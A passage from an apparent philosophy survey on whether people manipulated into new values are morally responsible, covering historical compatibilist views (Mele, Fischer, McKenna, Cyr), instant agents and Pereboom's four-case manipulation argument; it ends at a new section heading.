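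Matt is somewhat harder to excuse than Sally because he acts on a selfish wish that he had always had and had often indulged. But he had built up his parental values to keep such wishes in check, and the scientists removed those values. On balance, De Marco's verdict seems right. The case also illustrates a worry De Marco and Cyr describe, that for any condition a theorist proposes to excuse manipulated agents, a critic can probably invent a new victim whom it fails to excuse.

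### Ownership, opportunity and values that a person cannot shed

Fischer and Ravizza ask what ordinary responsible people have that the victims lack. Their theory requires a responsible agent to have made the process behind her action, which they call a "mechanism", her own. According to Mele, they think she does this by taking responsibility for the mechanism, which consists in having certain beliefs about herself. She must see that her choices have effects in the world and regard herself as a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment when she acts from that mechanism. These beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence. Ordinary people presumably get that evidence by seeing what their actions lead to and how others react.

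Paul has probably taken responsibility for his usual way of making decisions. But De Marco explains that, on Fischer's view, bypassing can change a person so much that her action comes from a different kind of mechanism, for which she has never taken responsibility. This explains why Paul is not responsible for the loan if his mechanism is of a new kind. That is not obvious, because Paul deliberates about the loan as he has always deliberated about large expenses, and under that description his mechanism has not changed. It is new only if deliberating from parental values is a different kind of process from deliberating from selfish ones. A defender of the theory therefore has to say which changes in values produce a new kind of mechanism, and this is much like having to say which changes are significant.

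Another objection, from Mele, is that stories about manipulation do not support such a demanding requirement. They may show that a responsible agent must lack a certain kind of past, but a further argument is needed to show that she must have taken responsibility for something in the past. Mele illustrates this with the story of Phil, who seems to deserve credit for helping to build the house even though his belief that he is a fair target for gratitude came from surgeons rather than from his own past actions.

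In 2012 Fischer also wrote that a person must have "a reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through her character and practical reasoning. McKenna's historical theory is similar. On his theory, an attitude acquired through bypassing can undermine a person's freedom only if it is unsheddable, as Beth's new values were, and she lacked the opportunity to critically assess, endorse and sustain it using abilities that she had. De Marco and Cyr note, however, that McKenna has elsewhere argued that victims of manipulation in mid-life are just as responsible for their later behaviour as other people.

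McKenna's theory can excuse people whom NFMR does not cover. Suppose manipulators give a woman who has never thought about politics a fierce and unsheddable loyalty to a political party, and she spends her savings on its campaign the next day. Her old values did not rule this out, so Mele's first clause is false of her. McKenna can still say that she had no chance to assess the loyalty before it took hold. This looks like an advantage, since it would be odd if having no earlier opinion on a subject made people easier to manipulate into actions they are responsible for.

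However, a person may be able to resist an attitude that they cannot shed. Carl may be unable to shed his urge before he reaches the kitchen, but still be quite able to walk past the biscuits. A theory might therefore excuse Carl if it excused people whenever they acted on an attitude that they could not shed and had had no chance to assess. McKenna's theory avoids this if it applies only to values in the thin sense, because Carl need not see anything good in giving in to the urge. Otherwise, it needs to take account of how easily he can resist.

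In a 2008 book on responsibility and education, Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers distinguish an initial stage of a moral agent's development, in childhood, from a later stage in which the person has become a free agent. The distinction is useful because small children get their first values before they can assess much at all. If every value acquired in that way counted against a person's responsibility, few adults would be responsible for anything. An adult has the relevant capacities, so it makes sense to ask whether a change in her values engaged them. Haji holds that responsibility does not require a past, but that if someone has a past, it must be of the right sort. Mele counts this as a historical view like his own, but more ambitious because it includes an account of how children develop into responsible agents.

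### How large a change has to be

All these theorists agree that a trivial change does not excuse anyone, but they have not agreed on how to measure a change. De Marco lists two sets of considerations that might matter. One concerns the attitudes themselves: how many changed, how much each changed, how central they are to the person's "deep" or "real" self, and whether they include attitudes about her other attitudes. The other concerns her abilities, especially how easily she can resist or modify the changed attitudes.

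These considerations can conflict. One manipulator might make dozens of small changes to a woman's tastes in food, music and clothes, all of which she could easily ignore. Another might give her a single craving that she can hardly resist. The first change is larger if we count attitudes, but the second seems much more likely to excuse what she does. It seems reasonable to give more weight to her abilities here. However, ease of resistance cannot be all that matters, since both Pat and Paul find it impossible to refuse their daughters, and only Paul has an excuse.

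The size of a change also depends on the action in question. De Marco imagines a drug that is supposed to increase a person's empathy but also gives her a liking for comedy films. If the liking is strong enough, it may affect her freedom when she chooses between two such films, but it has no bearing on most of her other decisions that day. So manipulation may make someone unfree in one action but not in another, and it would be a mistake to ask whether it has made her unfree in general.

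Cyr argues against Mele using cases that fall between Carl's urge and Paul's transformation. His series begins with the subliminal message, which becomes more and more likely to work, and ends with manipulators making Carl eat a snack by the sort of brainwashing that Beth underwent. Mele thinks that Carl is responsible at the start of the series but not at the end. Nothing Mele has said rules out the implausible result that, at some point in the series, a tiny increase in influence takes Carl from full responsibility to none.

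Bypassing theorists can avoid a sharp cutoff by allowing degrees of responsibility. De Marco suggests that responsibility might decrease as the change produced by bypassing becomes more severe, or as the person has less capacity and opportunity to deal with it. Carl might then be fully responsible, someone in the middle of the series partly responsible, and Paul not responsible at all. This sensible reply brings the view much closer to Cyr's position that manipulation reduces responsibility. The two sides still disagree about whether manipulation alone can ever eliminate responsibility. Cyr thinks it cannot, and the intermediate cases do not settle the question, since a gradual decline can end at zero or above it.

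Treating freedom as a matter of degree also creates a difficulty when an intervention has both good and bad effects. An intervention might bypass a person's capacities but also make her better at recognising and responding to reasons. De Marco says that if all four of Mele's clauses are true of her action, she does not act freely, despite the improvement. If the intervention is milder and only reduces her freedom, the improvement has to count for something, but nobody has explained how to weigh it against the loss.

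### How responsibility could return

It would be strange if Paul could never deserve credit for being a good father, however long he went on being one. NFMR partly allows for his eventually deserving it, because it covers only "very recent" manipulation and so eventually stops applying to him. But NFMR is only a sufficient condition for not being responsible, so it does not specify when or why he becomes responsible. De Marco says a person may recover responsibility for acting on bypassed attitudes after she has had the right sort of opportunity to shed them, learn to resist them, or integrate them into her other values.

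This is easiest to understand when the manipulation is local, affecting only one or a few attitudes. De Marco adapts an example from Fischer and Ravizza in which manipulators secretly implant in Judith a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane in the face. The desire is difficult to resist, and when Judith sees Jane the next day, she punches her. Suppose she does not act freely. The manipulators left the rest of her mind alone, so if she thinks about the desire afterwards, she can judge it by the values she has always had, and she may well be horrified.

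De Marco suggests that Judith can act freely on the desire if she has had the opportunity to evaluate it and decides that she does not want to change it significantly. If she instead decides that she ought to weaken it or get rid of it, she still does not act freely on it as long as she has had no opportunity to do so or to learn to resist it reliably in similar situations.

De Marco's view depends on whether the agent had an opportunity to deal with the desire, not on whether she succeeded. Suppose Judith learns of an effective treatment, has every chance to take it, and doesn't bother. When she next punches Jane, she can no longer claim that she had no opportunity to deal with the desire. People usually judge bad habits and short tempers in the same way, with less sympathy for someone who has had years to work on the problem than for someone who has just discovered it.

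Local manipulation can also leave a person with an attitude she is glad to have. If a drug makes her better at noticing when she is hurting others, and she already believed she ought not to hurt them, she can quickly endorse the change on the basis of values the drug did not affect. A man who was proud of his aggression would find it much harder to accept being made gentler by a drug. De Marco is mainly interested in such examples because of proposals for compulsory brain treatment of offenders, but they also show that the same change can be easy for one person to make her own and difficult for another.

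Paul's manipulation is more global, because it replaced most of the values by which he might judge his new attitudes. On the morning before he took out the loan, he had an opportunity to reflect on those attitudes, and he used it. If that had been enough, he would have been responsible for the loan. Fischer and McKenna therefore need to explain why this opportunity did not count, rather than just say that he lacked one. De Marco thinks part of the trouble is that implanted attitudes wholly guided Paul's assessment. Paul approved of being a devoted father because he was already judging as a devoted father would. Fischer could say that this opportunity was not reasonable and fair, but he would then have to say what a fair one would be like.

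Mele describes how someone in this position might recover. A year after her brainwashing, Beth has come to embrace her devotion to philosophy as part of a package that supports what she has always valued most, which the brainwashers left unchanged. De Marco adapts the story to Paul. Suppose Paul had always valued his own happiness above everything else and still does. Over the year, he learns that nothing makes him happier than his children's welfare and his relationship with them. He can now approve of his parental values by a standard he held before the scientists intervened.

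Cyr objects that it is unclear why this could not happen immediately. If all Paul needs is an old value that supports the new ones, he might notice the connection on the first morning. Mele says that Beth benefits from a year's experience of her new life, which seems to be the start of an answer. On the first morning Paul can only guess that being a good father will make him happy, whereas after a year he has evidence. But that evidence partly depends on the manipulation. His children's welfare makes him so happy largely because the scientists made him care about it. If they had given him a passion for stamp collecting instead, a year of it might have met his old standard just as well.

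This explanation also works only for victims who keep an important old value that happens to support the new ones. It doesn't cover those who lost all their important old values or whose surviving values all conflict with the new ones. De Marco concludes that no bypassing theorist has yet fully explained how people recover responsibility after global manipulation. Requiring them to find a standpoint free of their manipulators' influence would be too strict, since ordinary people cannot find one free of their parents' and teachers' influence.

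Cyr avoids the question of when responsibility returns, because he thinks it never entirely goes away. Beth is slightly responsible on the first day, and her responsibility grows as she reflects on her values and shapes them through her choices, much as a child's does. This makes the timing simpler to explain, but it means that Sally is slightly responsible for murder on her one bad day. It also doesn't completely remove the difficulty about Paul's reflection. If his implanted values guide all his choices during the year, Cyr has to explain why making those choices gives Paul more control over his character, when scientists supplied the values behind them. Cyr can answer that children also start from values they did not choose, and that nobody thinks this prevents them from gradually taking charge of their characters.

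## Agents without a past, young children, and the view that history is irrelevant

Historical compatibilists disagree about whether a responsible person needs to have a past. Fischer and Ravizza think she does, because their theory requires her to have taken responsibility for how she makes decisions, which is a positive historical condition. Mele's NFMR supports only a negative condition, that a responsible person must not have the kind of past Sally and Paul have. Mele points out that every positive condition implies that no agent could be responsible for the first thing it ever does. A negative condition does not imply this, so philosophers have tested the two by imagining people who begin their lives as adults.

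### People who come into existence as adults

Mele introduced one such person, Athena, in 1995. She comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and she has a robust ability to shed any of them. If she can shed them instantly but keeps them, they seem to be her own from the first moment, and she seems capable of being responsible for acting on them. David Zimmerman calls such characters "instant agents".

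McKenna prefers an instant agent who is more like ordinary people, who cannot drop their values at will. In his story, a god creates Suzie Instant as a psychologically healthy thirty-year-old who falsely believes that she has lived a normal life. Some of her values are unsheddable, and she is proud of the effort she thinks she put into acquiring them. Soon after her creation, she has to choose between two options, one of which would violate an unsheddable value. She acts on the value, though she could have done otherwise. Her false beliefs need not excuse her if her choice does not depend on them.

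The same god creates Suzie Normal as a fertilised egg and leaves her to grow up. At thirty she happens to match Suzie Instant exactly, faces the same choice and makes it the same way. A compatibilist can hardly deny that Suzie Normal is responsible. McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to excuse Suzie Instant just because the causes of her choice took a moment instead of thirty years. A defender of a positive condition will answer that the thirty years matter because they gave Suzie Normal chances to examine her values and change them.

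Instant agents may not be possible. In a 1987 story by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by coincidence turns it into a physical replica of Davidson. He argued that this "Swampman" would have no thoughts, because thoughts get their content partly from a history of contact with the things they are about. If so, Athena has no thoughts either and cannot act. Mele claims only that if she is possible, a responsible agent need not have a past as an agent.

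His "minutelings" avoid Davidson's objection. Technicians keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years and exercise their muscles, then give each body a copy of an actual person's psychology, complete with false memories. The being can live for at most a minute and must make a morally significant decision in that time. It can have genuine thoughts because its beliefs and values come from someone who acquired them normally. In *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, Matheson (2018) describes a similar solution proposed by Zimmerman, in which a creator who has a past can pass on the content of her own thoughts to an instant agent.

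Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling would be responsible for its decision. He suggests that such stories are hard to judge because an instant agent's first action may be a gruesome murder, whereas a child's first responsible action is ordinarily something trivial, such as helping a playmate find his shoes.

If even one possible instant agent were responsible for its first action, every positive condition would be false, whatever past it required. NFMR would be unaffected, because it excuses only people who held opposing values for years until manipulators changed them, which has not happened to an agent who has existed for a second. Someone could turn Mele's condition into a positive one by adding that a responsible agent must have acted at least once before. Mele thinks this addition would tell us very little more about responsibility. His caution is sensible, since the negative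 condition, if true, is enough to refute the structural view.

### Reasons to require a certain kind of past

Fischer and Ravizza defend a historical condition by appealing to cases of people like Van, who are only indirectly responsible, and cases of manipulation. As Mele objects, neither kind of case supports their further requirement that a person's view of herself as a fair target for praise and blame be based on evidence.

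Fischer is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that instant agents are possible. If one comes into existence already holding this view of herself, he has to explain why the view isn't good enough unless she learned it from experience. Phil's case raises the same difficulty without an instant agent, since his belief that people can deserve credit came from surgeons. Even a reader who thinks Phil needed this belief to deserve credit may doubt that it matters where he got it.

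McKenna argues for a positive condition in a different way, first asking why anyone would find a negative one plausible. He contrasts two versions of Ann, the industrious philosopher. The original Ann felt the pull of parties and romances as a student and worked hard to weaken it. The other, Ann*, had two obsessive professors for parents and absorbed their values without ever seriously considering them. If someone then brainwashes Ann* into having quite different values, this seems to threaten her responsibility for what she does next, but it cannot be because she has lost something she worked for. McKenna suggests that the brainwashing takes away her opportunity to shape her own values. She had this opportunity even though she never used it, and that is why she was accountable for the person she had become.

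If this is the reason, however, the underlying requirement is the positive one that a responsible person must have had an opportunity to shape her values. Suzie Instant has never had that opportunity. McKenna concludes that we should probably treat her and Beth alike.

Mele could reply that nobody took anything from Suzie Instant, because she did not exist before the god created her. This is true, but it makes Beth's excuse depend on whether someone took the opportunity from her rather than on whether she had it, which seemed to be what mattered. McKenna seems to have the stronger argument here.

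But his condition has a drawback, which he acknowledges. It is unclear how many real people have had much opportunity to assess the values they act on. Manuel Vargas has also argued that people who try to form their own characters often get results they could not reasonably have expected. A positive condition might therefore excuse many people who were never brainwashed. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* proposes a more modest condition, that a responsible agent must have a history in which nothing responsibility-defeating, such as severe manipulation, happened to her. Ordinary people can easily meet this condition, but Suzie Instant still fails it because she has no history.

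### The luck of a child's first values

Children provide a more realistic test, since they become responsible without having chosen the values they start with. Thomas Nagel introduced the term "constitutive luck" for luck in being the kind of person one is. In *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, Cyr uses this idea to argue against all historical conditions, positive and negative.

Human beings begin to exist at some point, so anyone who is ever responsible for anything must perform a first action for which she is responsible. She cannot be responsible for the character that leads to this action, because that would require an earlier action for which she was responsible. It follows that people can be responsible for acting from a character that is entirely a matter of luck. Beth's new character is also entirely a matter of luck. If there is no other relevant difference between Beth and a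 child performing her first such action, Beth can be responsible for staying late at the office to review a manuscript.

Cyr considers three differences that a critic might propose between Beth and a young child. One is that a child's first responsible actions are less serious than an adult's. But Beth might do something equally minor after her brainwashing, such as telling her father a small lie. Another is that Beth has much better developed capacities than a child. But this would seem to make her more responsible, and Cyr can remove the difference by imagining two children. Little Tony's first responsible action is to be kind to his sister. Little Anton has exactly the same psychology and does the same thing, but someone has just manipulated him into having Tony's values.

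The third difference is that Beth, unlike the child, has lost a character that she had helped to shape. Cyr answers with real-life conversions described by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Committed party animals turn into committed workers and can explain the change only by their age, and some people start to value parenthood the moment their unwanted child is born. We do not usually think that such people stop being responsible for what they do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every unchosen change of values removes responsibility, but it is less effective against Mele, whose condition covers only changes as radical as Sally's.

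McKenna agrees with Cyr about children. He writes of a similar pair that it is "just dumb luck" what values they start with, so it doesn't matter whether a manipulator supplied them. Mele reports that McKenna calls this position "Little Agent Internalism". On this view, a young child's first values may come from any source, but their content matters because some values are so objectionable that they impair the child's capacity for moral agency. McKenna would combine this view with a historical condition for adults.

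Mele replied in 2025 with a story about two little boys. Mickey, a very nice child, is about to be kind to a playmate, which will arguably be his first responsible action. Mike was a rascal who would have been unkind to the same playmate, but while he was asleep, manipulators replaced his values with ones that match Mickey's and made him believe that he is a fair target for praise and blame. The next day he is as kind as Mickey.

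Mele is strongly disinclined to say that Mike is responsible for his kindness. He admits that NFMR cannot explain why, since Mike was never responsible for a long-standing system of values. Mele appeals instead to the facts that the manipulators implanted the values without Mike's consent, that these values are very different from the ones they erased, and that Mike had no chance of doing the good deed without them.

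Many readers may find it easier to agree with Mele when he reverses the story. Manipulators give Mickey a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. Mele thinks this is partly because Mickey had already exercised some control over his values. Before he was responsible for anything, he had learned from the consequences of his behaviour and changed it. This was not enough control to make him morally responsible, but through it he had contributed modestly to the character that the manipulators took away.

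Cyr denies that this contribution can make a difference, because a child who is not responsible for how he influenced his values is just as lucky to have them as if somebody else had influenced them. Cyr therefore finds it intuitive that Anton is responsible for his kindness if Tony is. Early control does seem to count for something. A toddler who stops hitting other children because he notices that they cry has already done something to shape himself. But this difference is small, and Mele needs it to help explain why one boy is responsible and the other is not responsible at all. A general reluctance to blame small children, especially when adults have interfered with them, may also influence the judgment about Mickey.

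Mele uses adults like Sally, rather than children, as counterexamples to the structural view. So even if Cyr is right about Anton, he needs a further argument to extend his conclusion to Sally, because she, unlike Anton, has lost a character for which she was responsible.

### The argument for judging people as they are now

Defenders of the structural view do not think Sally's case is a problem for it. Frankfurt thought that what matters is what we are, not how we developed. "The fact that someone is a pig warrants treating him like a pig," he wrote, unless he is a pig against his will. McKenna, who was undecided in 2012, sees behind this view the basic moral insight that once someone is a mature adult and a responsible agent, we ought to evaluate her for what she does and how she is.

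Talbert defends a similar conclusion using the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that blame is a response to the ill will or lack of concern that people show in their actions. Not everything a person does expresses such an attitude. Warren Quinn, for example, imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw, although he thought there was nothing good about having it on. Acting on that urge would reveal nothing about his attitude to other people.

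By contrast, when the brainwashers give Beth Charles Manson's values, she considers other people's interests and decides that they are not a good enough reason to spare those people. Her new values shape her judgments, and through them her actions, as anyone's values do. Talbert concludes that her ill will is real and her own, even though she played no part in acquiring it. Talbert acknowledges that Strawson might have disagreed, since Strawson suggested suspending blame towards people who had been peculiarly unfortunate in their formative circumstances.

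Talbert also considers the victim's point of view. Suppose Beth's implanted ambition leads her to injure Ann deliberately, to hold back Ann's research. Ann knows that a calm and reflective person chose to hurt her out of contempt. Yet if Beth is not blameworthy, Ann has to treat the injury as if a wild animal had mauled her.

Miller, in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History*, offers a way to resist this argument. He describes Jason, a caring young man who has devoted his life to charity. Neuroscientists replace his values overnight, and he wakes up believing that the world would be better off without the "weaklings" he used to help. Jason's new attitudes fit together, and he can give reasons for them. On Angela Smith's theory, which Miller criticizes, this makes him answerable for them, and he is blameworthy because they violate moral norms. Miller agrees that Jason is answerable but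 denies that he is to blame. Like Neil Levy, he thinks we need to distinguish bad agents from blameworthy ones.

With this distinction, a historical compatibilist can accept almost everything that Talbert says about Beth. Her contempt is real, and Ann may recognise it, object to it and protect herself from it. Whether Beth deserves Ann's resentment remains an open question. Talbert would say that resentment is the fitting response to contempt, so nothing further needs settling. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the two sides, and stories about manipulation can do little to resolve it.

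Mele holds Chuck responsible because Chuck turned himself into a killer by deliberately hardening his own heart. Talbert's other argument is that only someone who already found a killer's life attractive would have done that, and Chuck did not choose to find it attractive. If Beth is excused because she acquired her values passively, it is hard to see why Chuck should not be excused too. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that people must be responsible for the values they act on. It is less of a problem for Mele's negative condition, which Chuck can meet without having created himself, as long as manipulators did not radically reverse his values.

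The passage of time is a problem for both sides. Talbert finds it implausible that Beth could live for ten years after her brainwashing without ever deserving praise or blame. Since she has an adult's capacities from the start, he can't see what would have to happen for her to become responsible later, so he concludes that she is responsible immediately. Miller agrees that time alone makes no difference, but he concludes that if Jason's values are unsheddable for fifteen years and he is not blameworthy at the beginning, he is still not blameworthy at the end. A bypassing theorist can avoid both of these uncomfortable conclusions only by explaining what the victim gains during those years, and De Marco concedes that nobody has fully done this for global manipulation.

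### Reduced responsibility

Cyr's compromise is that Beth is responsible, but less so than Ann. He bases this on an account of control in which responsibility requires a minimum amount of control, and more control above that minimum makes a person more responsible. Luck reduces control, so a person who acts from a character she had no part in shaping has less control over her action than someone who shaped the same character herself. Cyr supports this by noting that audiences soften towards a villain when they learn about his past.

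Cyr also uses the idea against McKenna's suggestion that Ann is merely responsible for more things than Beth. Suppose that a young boy, Anthony, is exactly like Tony, except that Anthony has previously endorsed the value he places on friendship with his sibling. Both boys perform the same act of kindness. Cyr thinks Anthony is more responsible for this act, not just responsible for more things in total.

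Cyr's view is easier to accept than that of structuralists who see no reduction at all. Vargas considers a version of the story in which Beth has evil values for a single day and judges her responsible because "boy, did she act with ill will". Cyr says that Vargas is biting the bullet. But as Miller explains, Mele uses this phrase for theorists who find a verdict counterintuitive but accept it at least partly because their theory requires it. Vargas reports that he finds the verdict intuitive, so the charge does not seem to fit him.

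Cyr compares Beth to a child and thinks both are only slightly responsible, because their characters are entirely a matter of luck. A weakness of this comparison is that we have other reasons to expect little of small children, who don't understand much and have poor self-control. Beth has an adult's understanding and self-control, so if she is still only slightly responsible, luck has to account for the whole reduction. The comparison of Tony with Anthony supports a much smaller reduction. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on the quality of a person's will, rather than on her degree of control, will see no reason for any reduction.

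### Matheson's ideal narrator

Matheson tries to excuse some manipulated people without appealing to their history. He agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that a responsible agent must own the mental states behind her action, but he thinks ownership depends on how those states fit together at the time. A person owns a mental state if it is part of, or partly grounded in, a coherent set of psychological states. He explains coherence by imagining an ideal narrator who knows everything about the person's psychology. Her action comes from a coherent set if the narrator can tell an intelligible story about it that draws on her memories, values and plans as well as her immediate motive.

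In one of Matheson's examples, a stage hypnotist, Garibaldi, makes Larry want to rob a bank and want to act on that desire. Larry meets the conditions Frankfurt set out in 1971. But someone telling Larry's story could say only that he robbed the bank because he wanted to and wanted to want to, since nothing else in his life explains the robbery. Larry does not own the desire and is not responsible. Harry, by contrast, robs banks regularly. Garibaldi only makes Harry's existing reasons more vivid to him, and Harry robs a bank he would otherwise have left alone that day. Matheson judges that Harry is responsible for the robbery.

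Local manipulation like Larry's is fairly easy for Matheson to handle. An earlier version of Sally's story is harder. In that version, Beth gets Chuck's values overnight and kills her neighbour George. Matheson doubts that Beth would merely be surprised by her new desire, as Mele supposes. A woman who remembered a lifetime of kindness would be horrified, and might well think she was going mad. Beth's memories conflict so badly with her new values that the narrator could not tell an intelligible story about the killing, and she therefore does not own it.

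The manipulators could solve this problem by replacing her memories too. But Matheson thinks that the killer would then be a different person from the sweet woman who went to bed, and would be responsible. Even if we insist that Beth is coherent and numerically the same person, he says that her character has changed enough for us to treat her as someone new when we judge responsibility. We are reluctant to blame her only because we are thinking of the sweet woman, who is innocent.

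This condition does not depend on history. Matheson notes that an instant agent could meet it if her creator gave her suitable false memories, just as a god could create a cake without baking it. He also allows that one implanted memory, perhaps of a religious conversion, might make the story intelligible without turning Beth into a different person. On his account, she would then be responsible for killing George. But it is hard to believe that this memory could make her guilty, since it gives her no more control over the killing and no better understanding of it.

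Mele's story may not need the extra memory. Beth already believes she has finally seen the truth about morality, and Matheson's narrator is supposed to mention how the agent thinks she became the way she is. If this belief is enough, Matheson's condition does not excuse her. If it isn't, he may also have to excuse Arpaly's party animals when they suddenly become hard workers and cannot say why.

### Other explanations of our reluctance to blame

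If Beth is as responsible as Ann, we need to explain why so many philosophers think she is not. McKenna, following Arpaly, suggests that they may be responding to the violation of her autonomy. The dean and his helpers seriously wronged Beth by taking away the character she had made for herself. We can recognise this and still hold her responsible for what she does now, even though doing so can seem to make light of the wrong.

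This cannot explain why someone would excuse Natalie, because the electromagnetic storm that took away her character did not violate her rights. A structuralist might reply that the loss itself upsets us. But that would bring the structuralist's explanation very close to Mele's, because he thinks the loss of a self-made character is part of what excuses Sally.

According to Cyr, Craig Agule has suggested that both blame and sympathy are appropriate responses to wrongdoers with terrible histories, and that the conflict between them explains our mixed feelings without making the wrongdoers any less responsible. This is a plausible account of how people react to Robert Harris, who was both a murderer and a victim of abuse. It does not explain why anyone would deny Manny credit for his daughter's loan, since sympathy for him would, if anything, make us more generous. This objection works only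 for readers who do want to deny him credit.

Another possibility is that we blame the manipulators so much that we have no blame left for their victim. Matheson warns against this mistake in discussing Harry and Garibaldi. Two people who act together can each be fully responsible for the same thing, so Garibaldi's guilt does not make Harry innocent. Being a victim is not always an excuse either, since people who were bullied may still be to blame when they bully others.

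Historical compatibilists can accept all of this. If they excused victims merely because the manipulators are guilty, they ought to excuse everyone whom a manipulator has influenced. Yet Mele finds it plausible that Carl is responsible for eating the snack, although a manipulator deliberately gave him the urge. Carl and Sally both have someone else to blame, so the difference between them is how much the manipulators changed them.

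McKenna separately explains why it would seem wrong to blame victims such as Beth after the manipulators have restored their old values. He compares this to blaming someone who is clearly at fault just as she falls into a coma. Continuing would be pointless, but she would still have deserved the blame. McKenna means openly expressed blame here. Miller also counts silent resentment as blame, and he thinks nobody should feel even this towards Jason, who still has his new values. A practical reason for keeping quiet cannot explain that judgment.

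Finally, McKenna asks us to imagine vividly that we are dealing with Beth ourselves, perhaps because she has insulted our child or cunningly cheated us out of money. She can reason about what she is doing as well as Ann could, and she could have chosen not to do it. McKenna thinks resentment might then seem entirely appropriate, even if we knew she had been brainwashed. He may be right about how we would feel. But he distrusts the thought of a murderous grandmother because it could distort our judgment, and anger at someone who has just insulted our child could distort it as easily.

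## Whether determinism, natural forces or manipulators make the difference

Mele uses Sally's story to argue that compatibilists should take a person's history into account. Incompatibilists use stories like hers to argue that compatibilism is false, because if determinism is true, ordinary people have no more control than Sally over the ultimate causes of what they do. A historical compatibilist who excuses Sally therefore has to explain why the same excuse doesn't apply to everyone.

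### The manipulation argument

De Marco and Cyr give the usual form of the argument:

1. The manipulated agent is neither free nor responsible for what she does.
2. There is no difference relevant to freedom or responsibility between her and ordinary agents in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, ordinary agents in a deterministic world are neither free nor responsible for what they do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a compatibilist has to reject one of them. A hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible, while a soft-line reply excuses her but finds a relevant difference between her and everyone else. Frankfurt, who thought it didn't matter how people came to be as they are, is committed to the hard line in nearly every case. Mele can take the soft line about Sally. NFMR excuses her because her values were suddenly reversed, and most people never undergo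 such a reversal, whether or not determinism is true.

This is a good answer as far as Sally is concerned, but defenders of the argument can choose a different victim.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, starts with a dramatic case of manipulation and changes it in steps until nothing unusual is left. In each case, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons, and earlier causes guarantee that he will decide to do so.

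- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states remotely. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. He would not have killed White otherwise.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason egoistically much of the time, but they never intervene later.
- **Case 3:** Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way.
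- **Case 4:** Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and he reasons in this way without anyone having arranged it.

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists four compatibilist conditions that Pereboom says Plum meets in every case. Plum's decision flows from his character without constraint, he endorses the desire that moves him, his reasoning is responsive to reasons, and he can grasp moral reasons and control his behaviour accordingly.

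Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. In his view, the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determine his decision in all four cases. Pereboom adds that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that arose spontaneously did the neuroscientists' work.

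Pereboom revised Case 1 because critics objected that the neuroscientists in his 2001 version, who controlled Plum from moment to moment, destroyed his agency altogether. In the revised version they intervene more gently, by pressing a button once. Pereboom compares the effect to that of hearing that the home team has lost, which can make a person more selfish for a while without stopping him from being an agent. But we usually blame people who behave badly after their team loses. McKenna suspects that neutral readers would change their minds about Case 1 if they realised how little the neuroscientists had to do. Pereboom therefore needs an intervention mild enough to leave Plum's agency intact but strong enough to make him seem blameless, and it isn't obvious that pressing a button once meets both conditions.

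### Ernie and the goddess

Mele's zygote argument avoids this problem because nobody interferes with the agent during his life. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws and exact state of her deterministic universe to create a zygote in a woman. The zygote will grow into Ernie, whose action will bring about the event. Bernie is exactly like Ernie and does the same thing, but his zygote came about in the ordinary way.

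Many people judge Ernie not responsible for his action, or at least less responsible than Bernie. Bypassing cannot explain this judgment, because Diana finishes her work before Ernie has any capacities she could bypass. As he grows up, he assesses his values and keeps or revises them exactly as Bernie does, and his old character never disappears overnight.

A bypassing theorist can reply that Ernie is responsible. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, Fischer takes this position and Mele allows that it may be correct. The reply takes the hard line about Ernie and the soft line about Sally. This is consistent because the two stories differ in exactly the respect that bypassing theorists care about. It also seems fairly plausible, since Ernie has had every opportunity to shape his character that Bernie has had.

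However, Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his free will in a way she would not like. Todd takes her confidence to show that Ernie is not free to do otherwise, and thinks this claim is arguably more intuitive than the claim that Ernie is not responsible. This is a problem for compatibilists who think responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise. Compatibilists who conclude from Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black that responsibility does not require this freedom can agree with Todd and still hold Ernie responsible.

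Todd also argues that the incompatibilist doesn't need to show that Ernie is blameless. If being part of Diana's plan merely makes him less blameworthy, then determinism must make everyone less blameworthy, which Todd thinks would be enough to refute compatibilism. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept that determinism makes people somewhat less blameworthy. Their reply seems right, because compatibilism as usually defined says only that people can be responsible even if determinism is true.

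### Reasoning back from the ordinary case

McKenna's hard-line reply runs Pereboom's argument in reverse. He starts with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. The two sides disagree about whether such a person can be responsible, so an open-minded inquirer should start out agnostic. If Pereboom is right that there is no relevant difference between neighbouring cases, she should also be agnostic about Case 3, and so on back to Case 1.

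This shows that claims about the cases' similarity can't settle the matter alone. They let us carry a verdict from one case to another, but not decide which verdict to start with. Pereboom can answer that the judgment about Case 1 is much firmer than agnosticism about Case 4, and for many readers it is. McKenna replies that our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices and may be unreliable in very different circumstances. Like Cyr, he also appeals to real-life conversions of the kind Arpaly describes.

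McKenna's strategy requires accepting that the cases are relevantly alike. Stephen Kearns presents a dilemma to encourage compatibilists to deny this. If the manipulation removes Plum's responsibility, he differs from ordinary people, whom nobody has manipulated. If it doesn't, the incompatibilist should be able to leave it out and still describe someone whom determinism intuitively excuses. Pereboom could answer that the manipulation only makes it easier to notice that the causes of Plum's decision are beyond his control, and that once we have noticed this, we can see it in Case 4 too. This answer is reasonable, but weaker if something more specific than determinism explains why we excuse victims of manipulation.

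### Control by another agent

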